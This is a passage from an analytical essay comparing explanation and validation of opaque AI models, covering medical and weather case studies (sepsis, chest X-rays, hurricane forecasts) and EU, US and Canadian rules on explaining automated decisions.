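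The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, and the data are compatible with ratios from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, and the upper limit just meets that standard. The trial therefore shows that the program did not make interval cancers much more common, but not that it made them rarer.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, did improve significantly. The calculation is

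sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

which gives 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 0.805 with the program and 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) ≈ 0.74 without it. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer. But the formula counts every cancer found at screening as a success, even one that would never have made the woman ill. The program's group had 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to unnecessary treatment. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

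Even so, this is the kind of evidence that defenders of the drug comparison ask for, and nobody had to explain the program's scores to get it. It supports using the program alongside radiologists, since at least one radiologist read every mammogram. It also applies to one version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that MASAI used version 1.7, which gave the top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers found at screening in a separate set of mammograms, compared with 93.5 percent for version 2.1. That is probably an improvement, but the score decides how many radiologists look at a mammogram, so a new version changes the procedure the trial tested. Unlike a drug, the software can be updated every year after its trial.

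Trials in other fields have also gone well. Sánchez reports a trial with 685 patients in which a program flagged possible growths during colonoscopies. It raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. In a study of 900 people with diabetes, another program looked for eye disease without a specialist checking its results. It detected 87.2 percent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of people without the disease. However, one before-and-after study found that after doctors began using AI routinely, their adenoma detection rate when working without it fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study's design can't prove that AI caused the decline, but a test of the program alone could not have revealed it.

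### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in its operations in June 2025. These models learn patterns from decades of past weather instead of simulating its physics. Meteorologists had thought that predicting a storm's strength required very fine detail, but Google DeepMind's model does it accurately with a grid of squares 28 kilometres wide. Its developers can't fully explain how, and the company's *WeatherNext* (2026) calls this an "open research question".

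The center can judge the model without an answer because it scores every forecast. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, describe the method. Every six hours the center predicts each storm's position and wind speed for up to five days ahead, and after the season it compares the predictions with where the storm went and how strong it was. Some storms are easier to predict than others, so the center also scores a simple baseline that uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms but no information about the current atmosphere:

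skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

If the baseline misses by 200 nautical miles and the forecast by 60, the skill is 70 percent. Negative skill means the forecast was worse than the baseline.

In the 2025 Atlantic season, DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks up to three days ahead slightly more accurately than the center's forecasters. Its lead then grew, and through September 6, 2026, its five-day track forecasts were up to 30 percent more accurate than the official ones, according to hurricane specialist Michael Lowry's Local 10 article *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Its forecasts of storm strength were only about as accurate as the official ones.

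Scoring also exposed a fault in a different AI model. According to Lowry, a model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted storm tracks well in 2025 but had negative skill for strength, because it vastly underestimated how strong storms would become. In August 2026, its developers added a correction that reduced the error by a factor of three when tested on the 2025 storms. Measuring the forecasts was enough to find the fault and test a remedy. But anyone who checked only the tracks would have missed the fault, so a model's good record on one output is not a reason to trust its other outputs.

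Average error also doesn't measure consistency between runs, which forecasters care about. For Hurricane Lowell in September 2026, DeepMind's track forecasts were the most accurate overall, but they jumped back and forth between runs, while the official forecast moved steadily east. Officials use these forecasts to decide on evacuations, so the center accepts some loss of accuracy for consistency. Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, says in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP report published by eNCA, that individual models can "wildly flip" from one cycle to the next. Forecasters use their experience to choose and blend models, and check live data from aircraft and satellites to see a storm's structure.

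The National Hurricane Center tested the AI models before using them for operational decisions but did not wait for an explanation of how they work, though it would still like one. Its science officer, Wallace Hogsett, says in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that researchers are trying to help forecasters understand why a model produced its answer.

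Hurricane forecasts are also easier to evaluate than hospital warnings, because predicting a hurricane's path doesn't change it. A doctor who reads a warning may treat the patient and prevent the predicted outcome. Doctors may also act before the warning, which can make a hospital model look much better than it is.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells medical record software, released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The first version was a penalised logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. This type of model can be readable, but Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive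 power* reports that researchers worried about the opacity of Epic's model because it was proprietary.

Epic validated its sepsis prediction model and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Wong, Otles and colleagues then tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model raised alerts in 18 percent of stays but missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

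The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons for the gap. Epic used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, although hospitals differ in how they bill for it. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. Under that definition, the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised.

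The same hospital later measured how much this mattered. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 stays and changed only which of the model's predictions counted:

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
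| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model was therefore no better than guessing before clinicians acted. In 85 percent of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. An ordinary evaluation of the model would count an alert that arrived between the order and the point when the patient met the criteria as an early warning, even though it gave the clinicians no new information.

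An explanation might have prompted someone to look for this problem sooner. The model's inputs included antibiotics, and a doctor who saw them in the formula could have asked whether the model was predicting sepsis or only detecting that a colleague suspected it. Answering that question would still have required a test like the one Kamran and colleagues ran.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to follow, but hospitals can tune it to their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Because the new version was both more complex and tuned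 locally, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from complexity.

Even with a good AUC, the new version produced many false alarms. When the researchers set it to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The score threshold needed to catch that share ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare, so Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had used Emory's threshold. The AUC also excludes some patients, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30 percent of the sepsis cases from the analysis.

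Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, ran the new version during 198,494 visits before showing its scores to clinicians. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition that gave 0.89, the AUC stayed the same when the researchers ignored predictions made after clinicians ordered antibiotics or blood cultures. It fell to 0.75 when they ignored predictions made after the first order for lactate, a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis. The new version therefore seems to predict sepsis fairly well before treatment, but how well depends on the definition of sepsis and on which predictions are counted.

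In August 2025, four years after the Michigan test, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version despite its known fault. Ninety-five organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version. None of these studies measured how many patients either version saved or harmed.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), John Zech and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of the NIH images. A network could therefore do well by recognising where an image came from. A rule based only on an image's source, which ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, would have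 an AUC of about 0.86.

The network reached 0.931 on new images from the same two sources but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The researchers also trained a network to identify the source of an image, and it was right more than 99.9 percent of the time. When they balanced the data so that pneumonia was equally common at both sources, the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals disappeared.

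Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee (2021) found a similar problem in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Many early datasets took images of COVID-19 patients from one collection and images of other patients from another. Networks trained on such data were almost perfect on held-out images but much worse on images from other hospitals. Heat maps and a second network that altered the images helped the researchers find out why. The models depended partly on text markers at the edge of the picture and on how patients held their shoulders.

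Both teams studied models they had trained themselves, so these cases are not records of harm to patients.

### The rule about asthma

The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk also never reached patients, because researchers found the problem first. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the case. In the 1990s, the most accurate model for the task was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A separate program learned the asthma pattern from the same records as a readable rule, and doctors could see that acting on it would be dangerous.

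The researchers had reason to think the network had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected the network for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns that the readable rules had not revealed, so they chose the less accurate logistic regression. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with an additive model that was about as accurate as the best opaque ones. They could see the asthma effect in the model and remove it.

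This is the strongest recorded case for explanation. Testing the network at another hospital would probably not have revealed the fault, because doctors there would also have treated asthma patients aggressively. A trial that let the network decide who received urgent care might have exposed the fault, but only after it had harmed patients. The researchers' decision also meant giving up substantial accuracy to avoid faults they could not see.

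### A score that predicted cost instead of need

Many American health systems use a commercial score to choose which patients with complex needs get extra help. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined one of these scores in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. At the hospital they studied, patients in the top 3 percent of scores were automatically considered for the extra help. Black patients at that threshold had about 26 percent more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score.

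The score predicted how much a patient would cost and did not use race as an input. The health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those who automatically qualified, and would have made up 46.5 percent if the score had treated equally sick patients the same.

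The model worked by the developer's measure, since it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. A list of the inputs that mattered most for one patient would probably have looked reasonable, because past illness and spending predict future costs. The most useful fact was that the developer had trained the model to predict costs, which anyone could have understood without seeing its calculation. When the researchers worked with the developer to predict a combination of cost and health instead, the disparity fell by 84 percent.

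### What would have caught the faults

In this table, ordinary testing means checking a model against the outcome it was trained to predict, on held-out cases from the same source as its training data. The weather model is the exception, because forecasters routinely score its predictions against real storms.

| Case | Fault | What exposed it | Would ordinary testing have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
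| Epic sepsis model, first version | Performed well mainly after clinicians had begun to act | Outside validation with a better definition of sepsis and its onset | No |
| Pneumonia X-rays | Recognised the hospital | Images from a third source | No |
| COVID-19 X-rays | Relied on markers and posture | Images from other hospitals, then explanation tools | No |
| Pneumonia risk | Treated asthma as protective | A readable model trained on the same records | No |
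| Care-management score | Predicted cost instead of need | An audit that compared scores with patients' health | No |
| European AI weather model | Underestimated storm strength | Routine scoring of forecasts | Yes |

A developer's good test result was therefore not enough in any of the five medical cases. Stricter validation, with independent testers, local patients and an outcome that matters, would have caught the problem in four of them. In the fifth, the asthma rule, a readable model revealed the problem, which testing could not have done safely.

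Even if validation is enough to protect patients, many hospitals don't carry out these simpler checks. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Paige Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 65 percent of hospitals in a 2023 national survey used predictive models. Of those, 61 percent had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients, and 44 percent had tested it for bias.

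### Who uses explanations at work

Interviews with people who build and use models suggest that explanations mostly stay inside the organisation. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues spoke to about 50 people at some 30 organisations. Engineers were the most common users of explanations. They checked which inputs mattered to a model and whether this made sense, usually before releasing it. Shapley values were the most common kind of feature attribution. The researchers list eight examples of explanations in use: five for engineers, three for loan officers, risk analysts or content moderators, and none for the people the decisions were about.

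The interviewees had several reasons for not showing explanations to outsiders. Some methods were too slow to run while a customer waited, and others risked revealing private data. Counterfactual searches often suggested changes that nobody could make. Explanations also conflicted with what experts in the field believed, sometimes because the model had learned a meaningless correlation. Some organisations therefore had an expert check each explanation before users saw it. This practice favours explanations that look plausible, so an organisation may hide a faithful description of a faulty model because the expert finds it strange.

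Data scientists who did not yet use explanations hoped they would help detect distribution shift. One organisation could measure how much each input was drifting after deployment but wanted to know which inputs had a large effect on the model. Even an imperfect explanation could help it decide which changes to investigate first.

Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 people from 20 companies and distinguished those who build models, those who try to find faults in them and those who use them. The interviewees valued explanations partly for building trust between these groups. An engineer who explains a model to a sceptical colleague may get useful criticism, but a convincing explanation may also win approval for a bad model.

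Smaller organisations got less out of explanation tools. Hopkins and Booth (2021) conducted 17 interviews, mostly at startups and small companies, for *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*. Few of these organisations had invested in the tools, and those that had reported only limited success. One startup couldn't afford to train several models on the same data to compare their faults, so it almost certainly couldn't follow Caraker and colleagues' advice to average explanations over at least 25 models.

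Krishna and colleagues' interviews about conflicting explanations are more recent, from 2022. But all these studies have small samples, and the researchers found many of the participants through personal or professional contacts. The studies also predate the widespread use of language models at work, so they are weak evidence of what organisations do in 2026.

### Faults that nobody found

The table includes only failures found by people who had both the data and a reason to look, so it would miss faults in models that nobody examined. The University of Michigan could compare Epic's scores with its own patient records. Obermeyer and colleagues had a score's inputs, its outputs and data on the patients' later health, a combination that companies rarely give to outsiders.

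Counting published failures can't reveal how common faults are. Suppose hospitals use 1,000 models, 100 of which have a serious fault, and researchers examine 50 chosen at random. On average, 5 of those 50 will be faulty, and if the researchers recognise four faults in five, they will publish 4 failures. They would also publish 4 if they examined all 1,000 models and only 5 were faulty, but that would leave one faulty model in use instead of 96.

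The record is also a poor basis for comparing validation with explanation. Outside validation exposed most of the known faults, but it is the method researchers most often apply to models in use, and it works best on faults that lower average accuracy. It can miss a fault that affects few patients or, like the asthma rule, one that appears in every hospital's records. The successes are not a random sample either, because a company has more reason to support a trial of a product it expects to do well. To find out how often each method works, researchers would need access to a random sample of deployed models and would have to apply both methods to each.

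## What laws and official guidance require

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general ban on opaque models. Both have rules that entitle a person to some explanation of a decision, and an organisation that cannot give one cannot lawfully use its model for that decision. Other rules require a model's owner to justify using it, which the owner can often do largely with test results.

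### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

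Neither article uses the word "explanation". The word appears in recital 71, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the articles but is not binding by itself. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes how scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a full right to explanation or only a very limited right to information. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, answered the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

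The case began when a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer (CK in the judgment) a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment to her, and the agency went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret. It had told CK only that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

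An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had broken the law. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough, although the agency had supplied nothing new. CK sued again, and the second court asked the CJEU what the agency had to disclose to her. The second court had appointed an expert, who thought CK needed the data about her, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

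The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The agency must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data, briefly and in plain language, so that she can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a model does not excuse its owner from explaining it. For a credit profile like CK's, the Austrian court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which states to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

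The bank with the hidden loan formula could therefore probably comply by telling the refused applicant that it used records of income, debt and employment, and that low debt would have led to a loan. Huang and Grote showed that such a statement can fail to reveal a false record. The judgment deals with that problem separately, because Article 15 also gives people access to the data about them. Aisha, the mortgage applicant in Huang and Grote's example, could ask for her file as well as an explanation, and would find the overstated debt there.

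The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. If the agency's real profile of CK differed from the result it had disclosed, the agency has to explain how it reached the real one. But CK has little way to check whether the explanation is true. The CJEU did not give her the list of other people's scores that the expert had recommended disclosing. When a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally refused access if a trade secret was at stake.

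In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS score in sentencing, although the company that made the tool kept its formula secret. The court required warnings about the tool's limitations and did not let the score determine the sentence, so the judge needed other reasons for it.

### When a score counts as a decision

A credit agency can object that lenders, not the agency, make the decisions. SCHUFA, the largest German agency, did so after a bank refused a loan to a woman SCHUFA had scored. It told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the factors and weights secret.

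In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the lender would have had to provide one without knowing how the agency calculated the score, and the agency would have had no duty to provide one.

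The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests. It doesn't cover an employee who weighs the score against other factors and sometimes overrules it. The two cases may be hard to tell apart, since the experiments on human decisions found that people often accept wrong outputs.

Courts have also differed on how specific the information must be. Górski reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam and the Austrian Federal Administrative Court required only the overall weights that a system gives to its factors across all cases. The CJEU's adviser in the SCHUFA case also wanted the reasons for the particular result. The difference matters to a refused applicant, because a statement that income usually matters most would be true of the loan model but would not explain why this applicant, whose income was sufficient, did not get a loan. The *Dun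 & Bradstreet* judgment supports the adviser's view, because it requires an explanation of how the agency used a person's data to reach a particular result.

Data protection authorities can also fine companies that explain too little. In 2023 the Berlin authority fined a bank €300,000 for not adequately explaining why its algorithm had rejected a credit card application from a customer with a high regular income and a good credit score. When he asked, the bank gave him only general information about its scoring procedure. He could not tell which facts had counted against him, so he could not contest the rejection.

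### The new European rules on consumer credit

Article 18(8) of the EU's second Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever a lender's assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. The consumer can demand a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also express a point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

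EU countries had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026, so courts have had no time to interpret it. Górski notes that its key terms are vague. The "logic" of an assessment, for example, could mean anything from a list of the data to a set of equations. Because the directive's wording resembles the GDPR's, Górski uses the GDPR as a guide to interpreting it. On that reading, the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment would also set the standard for the directive.

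The directive excludes mortgages, so Aisha could not use it, and its definition of credit probably does not cover an ordinary monthly phone contract like the one CK wanted. Aisha and CK would have to rely on the GDPR or on the EU's more recent AI Act.

### Article 86 of the AI Act and its start date

Most of the duties in the AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and access to public benefits, and certain AI systems in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of an Annex III system to make a decision about them, unless the system is for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation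 must clearly explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

The right in Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide it. Górski concludes that it will not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides a right to an explanation. An opinion article published by AlgoSoc similarly argues that the GDPR may limit Article 86's practical effect. Article 86 matters most where a person decides with a model's help. If a recruiter considers a model's score for an applicant and then rejects the applicant, the decision is not solely automated, so Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, but Article 86 can.

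It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act was due to apply in general from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), entered into force. It postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows, and the amendment doesn't postpone that chapter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows the general start date as unchanged. By its own terms, Article 86 has therefore applied since August 2026.

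Two other provisions weaken this conclusion. Article 86 depends on the rules that classify a system as high-risk, which are among those postponed. The amendment also rewrote Article 111, which deals with systems already on the market. If a high-risk system was introduced before the start date of Chapter III, the Act now applies to those who supply or use it only if its design changes significantly from that date on, although the Act's bans on certain practices still apply. Read literally, this exempts a hiring system introduced in 2026 from Article 86 until at least December 2027, and afterwards for as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

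A rejected job applicant who asks for an explanation in December 2026 can't be sure of getting one under Article 86. The applicant could reasonably argue that the delay doesn't cover Article 86, because lawmakers listed the sections they wanted to postpone and left it out. The European Union also justified the delay by pointing to late technical standards and late appointments of national authorities, and an employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell an applicant what role a score played in a rejection.

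### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit to a consumer must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of the required score or its internal standards. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must relate to the factors the lender actually scored, and suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision.

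The commentary also describes ways to pick the reasons when a lender uses a points system. The lender may choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just qualified, or below the average of all applicants. This choice of baseline can change the reason the applicant receives, just as it changes Shapley values.

Suppose a refused applicant gets 5 points for credit history and 10 for savings. People who only just qualified average 20 and 12, so the applicant is 15 points below them on credit history and 2 below on savings. By this comparison, the main reason for refusal is a short credit history. All applicants average 12 and 25, which puts the applicant 7 points below average on credit history and 15 below on savings. By this second comparison, the main reason is low savings. The commentary accepts both methods, but only the first shows the applicant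 how they differ from people who narrowly got a loan.

A refusal notice also leaves out much that European law may require. According to the commentary, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of credit history" can be a complete reason. Nor must the notice state what change would lead to approval. It can help an applicant recognise a false record, and a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lets people see and dispute their credit files.

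In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these rules to opaque models, concluding that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if it then can't give specific and accurate reasons. A 2023 circular warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on the regulation's sample form when the model had relied on something else. The bureau can withdraw the circulars, but the statute and the regulation would still require specific reasons, so a lender that couldn't work out why its model refused someone would still break the law.

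Lenders usually use an after-the-fact tool to identify the reasons for a complex model's refusals, so the accuracy of a notice depends on the tool. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings, so even when notices are accurate, the main reason they give may change after the lender retrains the model.

### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors want to know whether a model could lose the bank money or harm it in other ways. From 2011, the main US guidance on this was a letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve replaced that letter with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued jointly with two other banking agencies on 17 April 2026. The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

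The guidance recommends that a bank validate a model before first using it. Validation includes outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what happened, and a review of the model's "conceptual soundness", meaning its design, assumptions and data. The agencies acknowledge that checking against theory doesn't suit every model, and say that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for some. Explanation is therefore one option among several, and a bank could instead compare an opaque model's results with those of a simpler one. This is close to Rudin's weaker proposal that owners of opaque models report how accurate readable ones are.

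SR 26-2 also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism of a model throughout its life by experts independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get changes made. It warns that an accurate model can still be risky if the bank uses it for the wrong purpose, as a hospital would have done by using the pneumonia model to decide who needed urgent care. A bank that buys a model may never see its code or data, but the agencies still regard it as sound practice to understand the model's design and performance. If the business need is urgent, a bank may use a model before validating it, with closer monitoring or limits on its use.

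None of this is binding, and the document states that failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act against violations of law or against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. The document also excludes generative AI and AI agents, because they are new and changing quickly, and leaves each bank to decide what controls these systems need. A bank that used a language model to assess written loan applications would therefore get no specific advice about one of the least understood kinds of model it could use. The exclusion wouldn't directly harm applicants, because the bank must give reasons for a refusal whatever kind of model it uses.

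Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes a similar approach in Guideline E-23. The new version, published in September 2025, takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers insurers as well as banks and expressly includes AI and machine learning. It calls for stricter controls on riskier models but does not prohibit opaque ones.

### Article 13 of the AI Act

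Article 13 comes closer than the banking guidance to making explanation a condition of sale. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its known limitations and the circumstances that could create risks. Where applicable, they must also describe any features that provide information relevant to explaining the output. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes helping those people interpret the output and stay aware that they may tend to rely on it too much.

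These articles protect the person affected only indirectly, since the information goes to the bank, employer or hospital. The standard can also be read in different ways. A hospital might interpret a risk score well enough if it knew that 13 percent of patients with that score turned out to have sepsis, even if nobody knew how the model had calculated it. A stricter regulator might ask which inputs had raised the score. The words "where applicable" suggest that the Act does not require every high-risk system to explain its outputs.

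Both articles are in Section 2 of Chapter III, so the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2028 for regulated products. Until then, no general EU rule requires a developer to make a hiring or credit model interpretable to its buyers, although a lender that must explain its decisions to consumers has good reason to insist on interpretability in the contract.

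### Medical software in the United States

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises doctors is not a medical device, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it. Among other conditions, the doctor must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that the doctor does not rely primarily on the software. Software that doesn't meet this condition can still be sold, but it is generally a device, and its maker needs evidence that it is reasonably safe and effective.

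Software that analyses medical images cannot use the exemption from medical device regulation. In the United States, the breast screening program in the MASAI trial would count as a medical device even if it explained every score. Heat maps might appeal to radiologists, but they would not replace evidence that the program works.

In the United States, an opaque medical AI program can reach patients if it works, much as defenders of the comparison between AI and drugs recommend, but the evidence can be much weaker than for a drug. Most AI devices reach the American market through a procedure in which the maker shows that the product is about as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale, which usually doesn't require a randomised trial. In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding principles on transparency, which recommend telling users about a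 device's purpose, performance and limitations, and about the model's logic when that is available.

### Intelligence analysis

An intelligence analyst who tells a government that an attack is likely has to show the basis for that judgement. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued by the Director of National Intelligence in 2015, sets the standards. A 2004 law, passed after the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons, had called for such standards. Among other things, analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, consider alternatives, and argue clearly and logically. They must also explain why a judgement has changed since an earlier report.

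The directive assigns probability ranges to terms such as "likely" (55 to 80 percent) and "very likely" (80 to 95 percent). Analysts must not state an event's likelihood and their confidence in the judgement in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. For example, an analyst might think an attack is 70 percent likely but have little confidence in that figure because it depends on a single source.

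These standards were written for human reasoning, but they show what an analyst would have to add to a model's output. Suppose an opaque model puts the chance of an attack at 70 percent. The analyst can describe the model's data and its record, including how often attacks followed when it gave that figure. That would partly describe the method and the uncertainty, but it would not separate evidence from assumptions or give the reader an argument to examine. The analyst also could not explain why the figure had risen from 40 percent a week earlier. Because attacks are rare, the model's record may be too short to establish much. An analyst could use the output as a lead or as one piece of evidence, but would struggle to meet the standards if the whole judgement rested on it.

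Another directive, ICD 505, covers how the intelligence agencies govern their use of AI. ICD 203 is the one relevant to explanation, because it applies to the finished judgement whatever tools the analyst used.

### Which rules forbid an unexplained model

Whether a rule rules out an opaque model depends on what its owner must be able to say:

| Rule | What the owner must provide | Start date | May the owner use a model it cannot explain? |
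|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | 2018 | Not for solely automated decisions with significant effects |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A clear explanation of the credit assessment | 20 November 2026 | Not for assessing consumers, if the lender cannot explain the assessment |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, with doubtful effect before December 2027 | Yes, if it can describe these |
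| AI Act, Article 13 | Output that the organisation using the system can interpret | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Not for high-risk uses, if the output cannot be interpreted |
| Regulation B (US) | Specific principal reasons for a refusal | 1970s | Not for credit, if the lender cannot find the reasons |
| SR 26-2 (US) | Evidence that the model is sound, on a voluntary basis | 17 April 2026 | Yes |
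| Guideline E-23 (Canada) | Controls that match the model's risk | 1 May 2027 | Yes |
| Cures Act exemption (US) | A basis that doctors can review, or else compliance with device rules | 2016 | Yes, as a regulated device |
| ICD 203 (US) | Sources, methods, uncertainty and argument | 2015 | Yes, but hardly as the only basis for a judgement |

No rule in the table requires anyone to understand a model's whole calculation before using it. The strictest rules, which cover credit and automated decisions under the GDPR, require an accurate explanation of an individual decision. A model's owner can sometimes give that explanation without understanding the whole model, for example by changing one fact about the applicant and running the model again.

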